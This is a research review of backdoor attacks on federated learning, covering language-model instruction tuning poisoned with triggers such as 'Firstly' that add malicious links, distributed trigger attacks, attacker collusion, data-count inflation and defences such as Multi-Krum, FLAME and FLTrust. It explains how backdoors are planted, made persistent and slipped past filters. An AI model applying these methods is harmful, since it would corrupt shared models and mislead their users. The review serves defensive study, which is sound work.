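The most direct evidence on large networks comes from Zhang, Panda and colleagues, who compared GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, with a much smaller network of an older type. After 40 rounds of the ordinary attack, the backdoor faded much more slowly in GPT-2. They conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from high-capacity models. But the two models have different designs, and the attack began in round 0 for GPT-2 and round 2,000 for the smaller network. GPT-2 was also much better at the normal task from the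 start, predicting 29% of words correctly compared with 17%. Any of these differences could have affected how long the backdoor lasted.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that capacity is only part of the explanation. The ordinary attack and Neurotoxin used the same network on the Reddit dataset, and each lowered its normal accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network evidently had enough capacity for either backdoor. Yet after 40 attack rounds, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted three to six times as long as the ordinary one.

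In another experiment, the attacker relabelled ordinary images of one class as another, without any trigger. The effect lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, although both used the same type of 18-layer network. Zhang, Panda and colleagues attribute the difference to the honest clients, who each had fewer images of the affected class in CIFAR-100 and so did less to correct the error. Spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's sense can't explain the difference, because it covers only changes that leave normal answers intact, and this attack makes the model misclassify normal images.

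A parameter that honest clients rarely change may still matter to the model's accuracy. Once a model classifies frogs well, the weights it uses to recognise them receive only small updates, but changing them would make it less accurate. The measurements in *Neurotoxin* and *PerDoor* show that backdoors last longer in parameters that honest training changes little. They do not show that a larger model has more such parameters, or that its backdoors last longer for that reason.

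## How does each added contributor open another route for a backdoor?

Each client that joins federated learning brings its own data sources, equipment and staff, and an attacker could use any of these to introduce a backdoor. But each new client also reduces the weight of the other clients' updates in the average. Whether adding clients makes a successful backdoor more likely depends mainly on how much poisoning the attack needs.

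### Where a backdoor can start

| Origin | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| Poisoned source used by an honest client | Some of the client's training examples |
| Compromised device | One client's data, training and update |
| Dishonest member organisation | The same, usually with more data and more weight |
| Fake clients | Data, training and updates for as many clients as the attacker can register |
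| Colluding clients | Several clients, with agreed triggers, targets and timing |
| Attackers unaware of one another | One client and one backdoor each |

An honest client can introduce a backdoor by training on data from a poisoned source. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) give an example they tried on ChatGPT. A user told it to add a malicious link to its answer whenever a question contained a word such as "Firstly", and it did. If an honest company later trained a model on such conversations, "Firstly" could become a trigger.

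According to *FedGraph* (2026), an attacker who takes over a client also controls its training and updates. The attacker has less freedom in vertical federated learning, where clients hold different information about the same people, such as bank records and shopping history. The server holds the labels there, so a malicious client can't change them and poisons only examples that already have the target label, according to *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025).

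A dishonest organisation may have a legitimate reason to join a federated learning project. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of competing companies that train a recommendation model together, one of which adds a backdoor to promote its own products.

Clients can also lie about how much data they have. In federated averaging, a client's weight depends on its number of examples, which the server can't check. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a client reports a false number. If ten clients have 500 examples each and one claims 4,500, its weight rises from 10% to 50%. A limit on the length of updates, like the one Sun and colleagues tested, would not prevent this if the server applies the weight after shortening the update. Giving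 every client the same weight would prevent it, but an attacker could then gain weight by registering more fake clients.

Colluding clients can divide an attack between them, for example by each training on one piece of a trigger. They can also pool their results, as in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025), where compromised clients combine their separately trained triggers in every round, which gives them a trigger for each class the model can predict.

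### Central training has many contributors too

Centralised training can also have many possible sources of backdoors. A company that trains a language model on web pages relies on millions of authors, any of whom could be an attacker. Likewise, if 1,000 clinics send their records to one company, a forged record could come from any of them, just as it could if they kept their records and trained a shared model.

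When someone contributes data to a central trainer, the trainer decides how much those examples affect the model. A federated client controls its own update, so it can enlarge the update to multiply its examples' effect.

The other difference is that a federated server cannot see the training data. A central trainer can search the whole dataset for suspicious examples, or first learn features without the labels, as the DBD defence does. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a federated server has no clean data of the same kind to repair the model with, and no control over how clients train.

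Clients can search their own data for poisoned examples, but each has only a small part of the evidence. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided a set of questions and answers among ten honest clients, poisoned 10% of each client's examples, and had every client run a filter designed for central training. The filter looks for examples whose gradients form a separate group. When each client ran it only on its own data, the filter missed 21% to 53% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the trigger. The backdoor still worked 22% to 92% of the time.

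One remedy is for each client to send the server the average of its largest group of gradients, after a mathematical transformation that makes poisoned examples easier to separate. The server groups these averages, discards the outliers and returns an overall average, which each client uses to decide which of its own groups is clean. With 25 clients, this method found at least 92% of the poisoned examples in every test and reduced the attack success rate to zero. Sharing these averages therefore recovers much of what federated learning hides, without pooling the data. But the method relies on clients following the instructions, so it protects against poisoned sources and not against malicious clients.

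### What secure aggregation hides

In ordinary federated learning, the server sees each client's update. This is a privacy problem, because an update can reveal information about that client's data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

A simple version works with masks. Suppose three clients want to change one parameter by 2, 3 and −1. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

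| Client | True change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +50, +20 | 72 |
| B | 3 | −50, +70 | 23 |
| C | −1 | −20, −70 | −91 |
| Sum | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets the correct total of 4, but it can't tell whether client C's change to the parameter was −1 or −1,000. The server therefore can't shorten overlong updates itself and needs another way to enforce the limit, such as a cryptographic proof from each client that its update is short enough.

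Hiding updates also has a security benefit, because the server may be dishonest. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server used clients' updates to reconstruct examples resembling their data, then used these examples to plant a backdoor that put advertisements into a language model's answers. Clients could gradually weaken the backdoor by training the finished model a little further on clean data. This route does not depend on the number of clients, and a dishonest central trainer would not need to reconstruct the data.

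### More openings, less weight

Suppose an attacker has a probability $p$ of compromising each client, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least one of $N$ clients is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With 1,000 clients and $p = 0.1\%$, the chance that at least one is compromised is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. With ten clients, it is only about 1%. These figures assume that clients are compromised independently. If all 1,000 clients run the same software, one flaw might expose all of them or none. The expected number of compromised clients could still be one, but the chance that any are compromised would be 0.1%, and in that case the attacker would control all 1,000.

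The number of clients doesn't change the average share of weight held by compromised clients. If each client has a 0.1% chance of being compromised and all have equal weight, compromised clients hold 0.1% of the total on average, whether there are ten clients or 10,000. With ten clients, usually none are compromised, but any that is holds a tenth of the weight. With 10,000, several are almost always compromised, each holding 0.01%.

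Suppose a backdoor works once compromised clients hold a certain share of the weight. Real backdoors have no such sharp threshold, but the calculation shows why the risk depends so much on the share required.

| Clients | Chance of at least one compromised client | Chance of success if the backdoor needs 1% of the weight | Chance of success if it needs 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
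| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | practically zero | 97% |

If a backdoor needs more than 0.1% of clients to be attackers, a large federation is eventually safer than a small one, but if it needs less, a large federation is almost certain to have enough attackers. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiment, attackers who only poisoned their data needed a share above 0.1%, while those who enlarged their updates needed less. Limiting the size of updates can therefore determine whether adding clients makes a federation safer or more vulnerable.

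Adding clients would be riskier if a backdoor needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents however much clean data there was, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If one client could supply that number, adding clients would never dilute the backdoor enough to prevent it, and the risk would depend on the chance that at least one client is compromised. But those experiments used central training, so they don't show whether the number stays constant when a server averages the results of separate training.

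A compromised client also has no effect until the server selects it. If the server samples ten of 100 clients in each round, a single attacker takes part in 10% of rounds. For four attackers, the chance that at least one takes part is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{96}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 35\%$$

The fraction is the chance that all ten places go to the 96 honest clients. The result is a little under 40% because about 5% of rounds include two or more attackers. Hao and colleagues use the same hypergeometric distribution for the number of attackers per round.

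Over a long training run, the lone attacker is almost sure to be selected at least once, since the chance of missing 50 rounds in a row is about 0.5%. But if a server samples 1,000 of ten million phones in each round, a particular phone has only about a 10% chance of taking part at least once in 1,000 rounds. An attacker who controlled 10,000 of those phones, or 0.1%, would still be present in about 63% of rounds. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK* that exposure depends on the malicious updates that reach the server, and most of the studies they reviewed do not report these.

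### Attackers who don't know about each other

With many clients, there may be several unrelated attackers. A model can contain many backdoors at once, as Manoj and Blum proved for simple classifiers, but training may not produce one that contains them all.

Nguyen and colleagues tested up to eight independent attackers among 100 clients, with ten clients in each round. Every attacker had its own target label and its own trigger, a rectangle of 24 pixels in the top left corner of the image. The rectangles had different shapes, from one long row to one long column. When attackers took part continuously without enlarging their updates, the average attack success rates were:

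| Images | One attacker at a time | Eight attackers together |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 85% |
| MNIST | 97% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94% | 0% |

On the first three datasets the backdoors mostly coexisted, though the weakest of the eight on CIFAR-10 worked only 27% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all eight failed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small, or the classes too many, for it to learn everything at once. That would fit limited capacity, but accuracy on normal images also fell from 53% to 38%, so the attackers may have disrupted training instead. The test was also extreme, because with all eight attackers in every round, only two of the ten clients would have been honest.

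Attackers who each attacked once, ten rounds apart, did much worse. Each multiplied its update by 100. Its backdoor worked almost perfectly at first but had nearly disappeared by the time of the next attack. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the average success rate was 28% on Fashion-MNIST and below 4% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rival attackers were probably not the only cause of this decline, since a single attacker's backdoor also faded on most datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, the single attacker's success rate recovered to nearly 70% after 100 rounds.

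*Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic schedule. Three attackers, unaware of each other, could act only when the server randomly selected them during a 100-round window, so each could expect about ten turns. With the attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 32%, and the gap between the best and worst attackers was 88 percentage points, so one attacker succeeded and the other two almost completely failed. Neurotoxin reached an average of 53% with a gap of 90 points.

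Li, Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the network treats different triggers as much the same. Images with any of the triggers end up close together in its internal features, away from all the normal classes. The attackers then compete over which label that region gets. This resembles the earlier finding that a network learns poisoned examples more slowly when they have many target labels.

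*Coward* reports a test without averaging, which makes the conflict between backdoors easier to see. Li, Gu and colleagues centrally trained one network on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor triggered by a subtle warping of the image, then added a second backdoor with a pixel pattern as its trigger and a different target label. The first backdoor weakened steadily as the network learned the second, and clearly more than it did under further training on clean images. They conclude that backdoors with different targets tend to suppress each other, whereas earlier work had found that backdoors with the same target tend to coexist.

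Several attackers' backdoors can coexist, though. Li, Zhao and colleagues designed an attack called Mirage, in which each attacker adjusts its trigger until the network processes triggered images like ordinary images of the target class. The attacker trains a small detector to distinguish the two kinds of image by their features in the current shared model, then changes the trigger to fool the detector. Since the attackers have different target classes, their triggered images end up with different features. With three attackers, all the backdoors worked about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, and with five the average was still 98%. An older attack, A3FL, which optimises the trigger to withstand attempts to unlearn it, did equally well with three attackers when the server had no defence.

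So attackers can avoid interfering with each other without communicating. Coordination may still help those using simpler methods. In *Act in Collusion* (2024), three attackers who planned their different targets together achieved average success rates between 88% and 96% on three image collections.

### Poisoned sources in language-model tuning

Organisations can use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on examples of instructions and good answers, with clients usually training only adapters. Many of these examples come from users, crowd workers or public collections, so an honest client could realistically train on data from a poisoned source.

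Zhao, Hu and Liu tested this case with ten honest clients and two models of 7 billion parameters each. The poisoned examples contained either the word "Firstly" or a few meaningless strings such as "cf", and their answers ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. With 10% of all examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 93% to nearly 100% of the time. "Firstly" worked about as well as the meaningless strings. Accuracy on normal questions changed little as the amount of poison varied.

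They also varied how many clients had poisoned data and how much each of those clients had. The third column follows from the first two because all clients had datasets of the same size.

| Affected clients | Poisoned share of each one's data | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | below 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | above 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | above 70% |
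| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | about 95% |

One careless client was not enough to implant the backdoor, which shows that averaging protects the model when nobody enlarges an update. But 2% poisoned data spread over all the clients worked about as well as 4% concentrated in four of them, or better. A possible reason is that once a client's own copy of the model has learned the backdoor, extra poisoned examples add little to its update, while clean clients still dilute it. When every client has some poisoned data, every update moves the shared model towards the backdoor. Consistent with this, the part of the combined update that carried the backdoor grew quickly, peaked and then faded, and it peaked sooner when more clients had poisoned data.

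In the paper's experiments, two defences that discard unusual updates kept attack success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. They failed when affected clients were the majority, because a backdoored update was then no longer unusual. These results are less bleak than the paper's abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

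*ProtegoFed* extends the evidence to nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. With 25 honest clients and 10% of each client's data poisoned, attack success without a defence ranged from 78% to 99%. It did not rise steadily with size, as a model with 7 billion parameters had the lowest rate and the smallest model reached 80%. The models also came from different families, and with so much poisoned data, their success rates had little room to differ. A fairer test of whether large models are easier targets in federated tuning would use the smallest amount of poison that works.

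## Are several attackers stronger because they split the trigger or because there are more of them?

Several attackers are stronger than one mainly because they send more malicious updates. Splitting the trigger among them usually matters less, and can help or hurt depending on where the pieces are and how long the attackers train. Early research credited splitting with the whole gain because it compared four attackers who each had a piece of the trigger with one attacker who had all of it.

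### One trigger in four pieces

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack. In its experiment on handwritten digits, the complete trigger was four short white bars in the top left corner of the image. Each of four malicious clients stamped only one of these bars on its poisoned examples and labelled them "2". The attackers then used all four bars together at test time.

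They tested the attack on three image collections and on loan records. For the loan records, three attackers each changed two of six fields. In one version of the attack, every attacker took part in every round. In the other, each attacker took part once and enlarged its update, as in model replacement. For this second version on the digit images, the four attackers acted in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while a single attacker with the complete trigger acted only in round 18.

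When the attackers took part in every round, the split attack succeeded more often than the single attacker's on all four datasets. When they took part only once, both attacks worked well at first, but the split attack lasted longer. On the digit dataset, the split attack still worked 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single attacker's. Xie and colleagues concluded that the distributed attack is more effective, more persistent and better at getting past defences.

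### Two changes at once

Xie and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by matching the number of pixels the attackers altered. But other differences remained, for example in the digits experiment with attackers in every round. In that experiment, each malicious client poisoned 20 of the 64 images in a batch, each bar had four pixels, and ten clients took part in each round.

| | One attacker, complete trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
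|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels, one batch per attacker | 20 × 16 = 320 | 4 × 20 × 4 = 320 |
| Poisoned images in those batches | 20 | 80 |
| Malicious updates per round | 1 | 4 |
| Attackers' share of the average | 10% | 40% |

The comparison therefore changes both the number of attackers and the trigger each one uses. To separate the two effects, one also needs the success rate of four attackers who all use the complete trigger. If $s$ is the success rate,

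$$s_{4,\text{pieces}} - s_{1,\text{complete}} = \left(s_{4,\text{complete}} - s_{1,\text{complete}}\right) + \left(s_{4,\text{pieces}} - s_{4,\text{complete}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding attackers, and the second is the effect of splitting the trigger. Xie and colleagues measured only the sum of the two effects.

An appendix to their paper comes closer to separating the two explanations. In one variant, the single attacker acted four times, with a quarter of the usual share of poisoned examples each time. The split attack was still better on the digit and loan datasets, but the single attacker was better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. In another variant, which reduced the single attacker's dataset instead of its poison fraction, the split attack lasted longer on all three image datasets. Both variants gave the single attacker only a quarter as many poisoned examples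 in total as the four attackers had. Xie and colleagues nevertheless thought the first variant unfairly favoured the single attacker, because one client could attack four times.

Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of coordinated backdoor attacks, published up to November 2026, and found none that compared a split trigger with the complete trigger when used by the same attackers. Some later attacks added more clients. One gives 14 clients different combinations of four trigger pieces, but it was compared with the original four-client attack. Twelve of the studies did not report how long the backdoor lasted once only honest clients were training.

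According to *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), splitting the trigger makes each update look less abnormal but weakens each client's signal, so the attack often needs more poisoned data or more time.

### Separating the two effects

Lian and colleagues ran the missing comparison as part of 875 training runs. They divided the data among 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round with equal weight. For 200 rounds, the attackers trained on poisoned data whenever the server selected them, and did not enlarge their updates. They then left, and honest clients trained for another 100 rounds. Each comparison used the same clients, data and random selection of participants for every version of the attack.

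The table gives the complete trigger's attack success rate when the attackers left and again 100 rounds later. Each figure is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

| Data and network | One attacker, complete trigger | Four attackers, complete trigger | Four attackers, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 87% / 82% | 99% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 42% / 18% | 92% / 67% | 36% / 29% |
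| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 64% / 62% | 98% / 96% | 99% / 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 30% / 19% | 94% / 79% | 41% / 25% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 52% / 17% | 87% / 53% | 86% / 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 11 layers | 46% / 24% | 81% / 61% | 75% / 44% |

On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, four attackers with the complete trigger (middle column) did just as well as attackers who split it (last column), and their backdoor lasted longer. The gain of about 35 percentage points from the first column to the last is therefore not evidence that splitting helps.

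Adding attackers increased success in every seed across 30 such comparisons, which included further datasets and a version with 14 attackers. The average gain ranged from 7.5 points, where a single attacker already succeeded about 92% of the time, to 83.4 points, with 14 attackers. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Lian and colleagues tuned the attackers' training for four attackers with the complete trigger and did not retune it for one.

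The same tuning explains why the pieces did so badly on the small convolutional networks. Attackers there made only two passes over their data per round, which was enough to install the complete trigger but often not the pieces. When Lian and colleagues allowed both attacks two, four or six passes and used the best setting for each, the pieces did better than the complete trigger by about 1 to 5 points on Fashion-MNIST and 2 to 9 points on MNIST.

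Where the two attacks were tuned equally, splitting the trigger lowered the success rate by up to 16.5 points in some settings and raised it by up to 18.5 points in others. Adding attackers raised it in all 30 of these comparisons, though sometimes by less than the largest gains from splitting.

The attack with 14 clients fits this pattern. Giving the clients different combinations of trigger pieces instead of the complete trigger added 1 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and at most 2 on Fashion-MNIST. Using 14 attackers instead of one added 49 to 58 points on CIFAR-10 and 75 to 83 on Fashion-MNIST.

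### More attackers or more updates?

Four attackers have more poisoned examples than one, and they also send more updates. Another version of the experiment separates these effects by having four attackers use the complete trigger but poison only a quarter as many examples each. Together, they had on average no more poisoned examples than the single attacker. On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, this reduction removed only 6 of the 35 points that the extra attackers had added. On Fashion-MNIST with the small convolutional network, it removed 24 of 65 points. Most of the gain at the end of the attack therefore came from the additional malicious updates and their weight in the average. In Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiments with language models, poisoned data also did more damage when it was spread over more clients.

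The updates do not have to come from different clients. Lian and colleagues partly reproduced the version of Xie and colleagues' attack in which attackers enlarge their updates, using CIFAR-10 and injections in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. Every attack succeeded between 90% and 98% of the time right after the last injection. The differences appeared over the next 100 rounds:

- Four attackers with pieces kept 8.5 points more than one attacker who injected once, which reproduces the advantage that Xie and colleagues had reported.
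- Four attackers with the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more than that single attacker.
- One attacker who injected the complete trigger four times came within 6.1 points of the four attackers who used it. This also put the lone attacker about 7 points ahead of the four with pieces.

The advantage in this setting came from injecting four times, and splitting the trigger reduced it. The first two comparisons cover only four seeds because one run failed, and they are not among the 30 comparisons in which adding attackers always helped. Immediately after the last injection, the gain from adding attackers averaged only 4 points and was negative in at least one seed.

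A single client can replace several only if the server selects it often enough, which is unlikely in a federation of millions of phones.

A single attacker with a better method might also narrow the gap. Lian and colleagues tested an adaptation of Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last, but it did worse than their ordinary single attacker on most of the networks. They warn that their adaptation may be weaker than the tuned original.

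### What does a model learn from pieces?

Lian and colleagues tested every combination of the four trigger pieces and found that no model trained on separate pieces needed all four for the attack to work. After split training, the best single piece had a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success rate, compared with 19% after training on the complete trigger. In 19 of 60 split-trained models, one piece made the attack work at least 80% of the time.

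A linear classifier shows why this might happen. Suppose the features of a handwritten 4 put the score for "4" three units above the score for "2". If the attackers train on the complete trigger, its four pieces together only have to add 3 units, or 0.75 each. If each piece appears alone in training, it has to add all 3 units, so the complete trigger adds 12.

This requires enough training for each piece to reach full strength, which is consistent with the pieces failing after only two passes. It also suggests that the complete trigger should last longer after split training, because honest clients have more to erase. That happened in the fully connected networks and, on average, in the small convolutional ones after six passes, but not on CIFAR-10 with the bars close together, so the linear picture is incomplete.

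Xie and colleagues emphasised how weak the pieces of the trigger were alone. In their example, the model classified an image of a 4 correctly when any one of the trigger's four bars was added, but classified it as a 2 when all four were added. They also found that the complete trigger worked better than any single piece. It did in the new results too, but the difference was usually small. The complete trigger added a median of 13 points to the success rate of the best piece, compared with 76 points after training on the complete trigger.

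The attackers' pieces of the trigger can also overlap. When each attacker used two of the four bars, the CIFAR-10 backdoors' success rate after 100 honest rounds was 10 to 14 percentage points higher than when each used one bar. These backdoors lasted about as long as those from the complete trigger, although each poisoned image had only half as many altered pixels.

### Where the pieces are placed

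In the original attack, the four bars are a few pixels apart. Lian and colleagues moved them and measured how much success each attack kept on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds. With the 18-layer network, the split attack was 9.6 points behind the complete trigger when the bars were close together, 3.8 points ahead when they were eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points ahead when they were in the four corners of the image. Moving the bars from close together to the corners improved the split attack by 28.5 points and the complete trigger by 2.3.

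With the bars in the corners, the split attack also won in every seed with the 11-layer network, on black-and-white CIFAR-10 images and on German traffic signs. Its average lead after 100 honest rounds ranged from 2.6 points on the traffic signs to 18.5 points on the black-and-white images.

Xie and colleagues had found the opposite. Their split attack had low success rates when the pieces of the trigger were in the corners of the image. They suggested that a convolutional network could not recognise such a spread-out trigger because it processes small neighbourhoods of pixels. But if each piece works on its own, the network doesn't need to detect them together.

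The two groups also trained their attackers differently. In Xie and colleagues' layout test, each attacker injected one enlarged update, while in the newer test the attackers took part repeatedly without enlarging their updates. Corner pieces also failed in the newer experiments on small convolutional networks, where they were about 63 points behind the complete trigger when the attackers left. Those attackers made only two passes over their data, and nobody has repeated the test with more passes.

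It is also unclear whether distance is the cause, because moving the bars to the corners puts them both further apart and closer to the edge of the image.

### Do pieces get past defences?

Xie and colleagues' most striking result under a defence was against FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another. On the digits, the split attack succeeded 91.55% of the time in round 30, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker. FoolsGold had not reduced the single attacker's weight, and it gave almost full weight to each of the four attackers who split the trigger, so together they had about four times as much weight. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to this larger total weight.

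In *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the split trigger did worse than the complete one under FoolsGold, although splitting could in principle help there because attackers with different pieces may send less similar updates. With 10% of clients malicious in both cases, the split trigger had a 23% success rate on CIFAR-10 and the complete one 87%. Without a defence, the rates were 38% and 58%. *BackFed* attributes the split trigger's weakness to attackers not taking part in the same rounds. This can be only part of the reason, because when Lian and colleagues forced all four attackers into every round, the split trigger still trailed the complete one on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 8 points after 100 honest rounds, compared with 10 to 17 points under random selection.

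They also tested four other defences. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to the others. FLAME groups updates by similarity, discards outliers, shortens long updates and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. The fourth defence limits the length of updates and adds noise, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. These are the results for four attackers on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, when the attackers left:

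| Defence | Attack success, complete trigger | Attack success, pieces | Malicious updates accepted, complete trigger | Malicious updates accepted, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 9% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| FLAME | 28% | 9% | 22% | 17% |
| FLTrust | 21% | 7% | 64% | 58% |
| Length limit and noise | 71% | 61% | 100%, after shortening | 100%, after shortening |

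Splitting the trigger did not make malicious updates harder to filter, and the attack was less successful with the split trigger under every defence. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust kept the success rate of both attacks below 3%. But all these tests used bars that were close together, so they don't show whether the filters would stop the more effective corner layout.

Splitting the trigger made the backdoor harder to remove from a finished model with Neural Cleanse, but only when the bars were in the corners. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes a model give the same answer to many images, then trains the model to ignore it. With the bars in the corners, this repair reduced the complete trigger's success rate from 86% to 35% in models trained on the complete trigger, but only from 93% to 58% in models trained on the pieces. After the repair, the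 split backdoor had the higher success rate in every seed, by 13 to 48 points. With the bars close together, the success rate after repair was 12% for models trained on the pieces and 21% for models trained on the complete trigger.

Since pieces of a trigger can work alone, a repair might remove the complete trigger but leave a working piece. This did not happen in any of the 30 models that Lian and colleagues repaired with Neural Cleanse. However, the repairs used only 100 clean images and reduced clean accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Two simpler repairs, fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning after removing parts of the network, left the backdoors almost unchanged.

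Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers that use the distributed attack as a test, eleven of them about defences, and found that none measured how often single pieces of the trigger worked on their own. The sample was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common this omission is across the field.

### Beyond image patches

Lian and colleagues tested only patch triggers in image classification, with four or 14 attackers among 100 clients. The server used ordinary federated averaging except in the tests of defences. With five seeds per configuration, all five would agree on the direction of an effect by chance one time in 16. The researchers added the tests of layout and repair after they knew the main results, and describe them as exploratory.

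An earlier study, *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), tested split triggers on graphs, which are networks of points and links such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It divided a collection of graphs among five clients, two or three of them malicious. Each malicious client inserted its own small pattern of links into its training graphs. The study compared this attack with one in which a single malicious client inserted all the patterns together.

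The attack with several clients was usually at least as successful as the attack with one. On one set of molecules, its lead grew from 17.5 points with two attackers to 20.7 points with three. In a test with 100 clients and one type of network, five attackers did no better than a single attacker (7% against 8%), but 20 attackers reached 20% while the single attacker remained at 6%. With another type of network, even 20 attackers succeeded only 2% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the additional malicious updates and poisoned data, which agrees with the results on images. But their main comparison also changes the number of attackers and the trigger together, so it can't separate their effects. Each added attacker adds a pattern to the complete trigger, which may make the single attacker's task harder.

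They came closer to testing the two explanations separately when they gave every malicious client the same piece of the trigger. The attack was no stronger than when the clients had different pieces, but they report no figures, and none of those clients trained on the complete trigger.

In graphs, single pieces often worked even after the model was trained on the complete trigger, sometimes as well as the complete trigger did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the pieces separately because they are placed randomly in each graph, whereas the bars in Xie and colleagues' images were close together. The image experiments slightly support this explanation. After training on the complete trigger and a repair that hardly weakened the backdoor, the best single bar worked 32% of the time with the corner layout and 20% with the compact one. Distance may therefore make pieces more independent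 in images too, but much less than in graphs.

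## Can a server tell a backdoored update from an honest client with noisy or unusual data?

A server can't reliably tell a backdoored update from an honest but unusual one if it has only the updates from one round. Wrong labels, rare data and poisoning can all make an update stand out, and a mildly poisoned update may stand out least. Extra information helps, such as a small clean dataset or a record of each client's past updates. But many defences still reject a large share of honest clients, and researchers have hardly tested them on honest clients with wrong labels.

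### A filter that rejects the wrong client

Multi-Krum is a filter that scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours. With $n$ clients, of which the server assumes $f$ are malicious, the score of client $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server discards the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. An older version, Krum, keeps only the update with the lowest score.

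Suppose five equally weighted clients train a model with two parameters. The first helps recognise frogs, and the second responds only to a patch in the corner of the image. The server assumes one attacker, so each score is the sum of two squared distances.

| Client | Data | Update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | (1.0, 0) | 0.08 |
| B | Clean | (1.2, 0) | 0.17 |
| C | Clean | (0.8, 0) | 0.17 |
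| D | Honest, 72% of labels wrong at random | (0.2, 0) | 1.00 |
| E | Mildly poisoned | (1.0, 0.3) | 0.22 |

D's update is short because its label errors mostly cancel out. With ten classes and 72% of labels wrong, the factor $\lambda$ from Priebe and colleagues' theorem is 0.2, so D pushes the model in the right direction but only a fifth as hard as a client with correct labels.

The server discards D and keeps E, which raises E's weight from a fifth to a quarter. The average change to the patch parameter therefore grows from 0.06 to 0.075, making the backdoor stronger. If E's attack had been cruder, with a second number of 1.2, E would have had the highest score and the server would have discarded it instead.

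An honest E could send exactly the same numbers if the clients were clinics, E alone treated a rare disease, and the second parameter responded to a sign of that disease. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about datasets applies here too, because a rule that uses only the updates must treat both cases alike.

### What each family of defence assumes

Outlier filters such as Multi-Krum assume that most clients are honest and that honest clients' updates resemble each other. Robust averaging makes similar assumptions but does not reject whole clients. The server can, for instance, take the median of each parameter separately. In the example, this gives (1.0, 0), which removes E's change to the patch parameter. The median would also remove the clinic's knowledge of the rare disease, because it discards anything that only a few clients have learned.

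A second family of defences shortens any update longer than a limit $M$ and adds noise, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. This works only if a backdoor needs either a long update or precise parameter values. It rejects no clients, so D keeps its full influence. But with $M = 1$, E's second number falls only from 0.3 to 0.29, and noise strong enough to hide a change that small would also obscure honest clients' contributions.

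Other defences check updates against trusted data. FLTrust, for example, gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to the server's own. If the server's update is (1, 0), D has a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible value, and E has 0.96. The comparison therefore keeps D in but hardly reduces E's weight. A real client with noisy labels would match less closely than D, because random errors never cancel exactly, and errors that favour one wrong class change the update's direction. The server also needs clean data that resemble the clients' data, which federated learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

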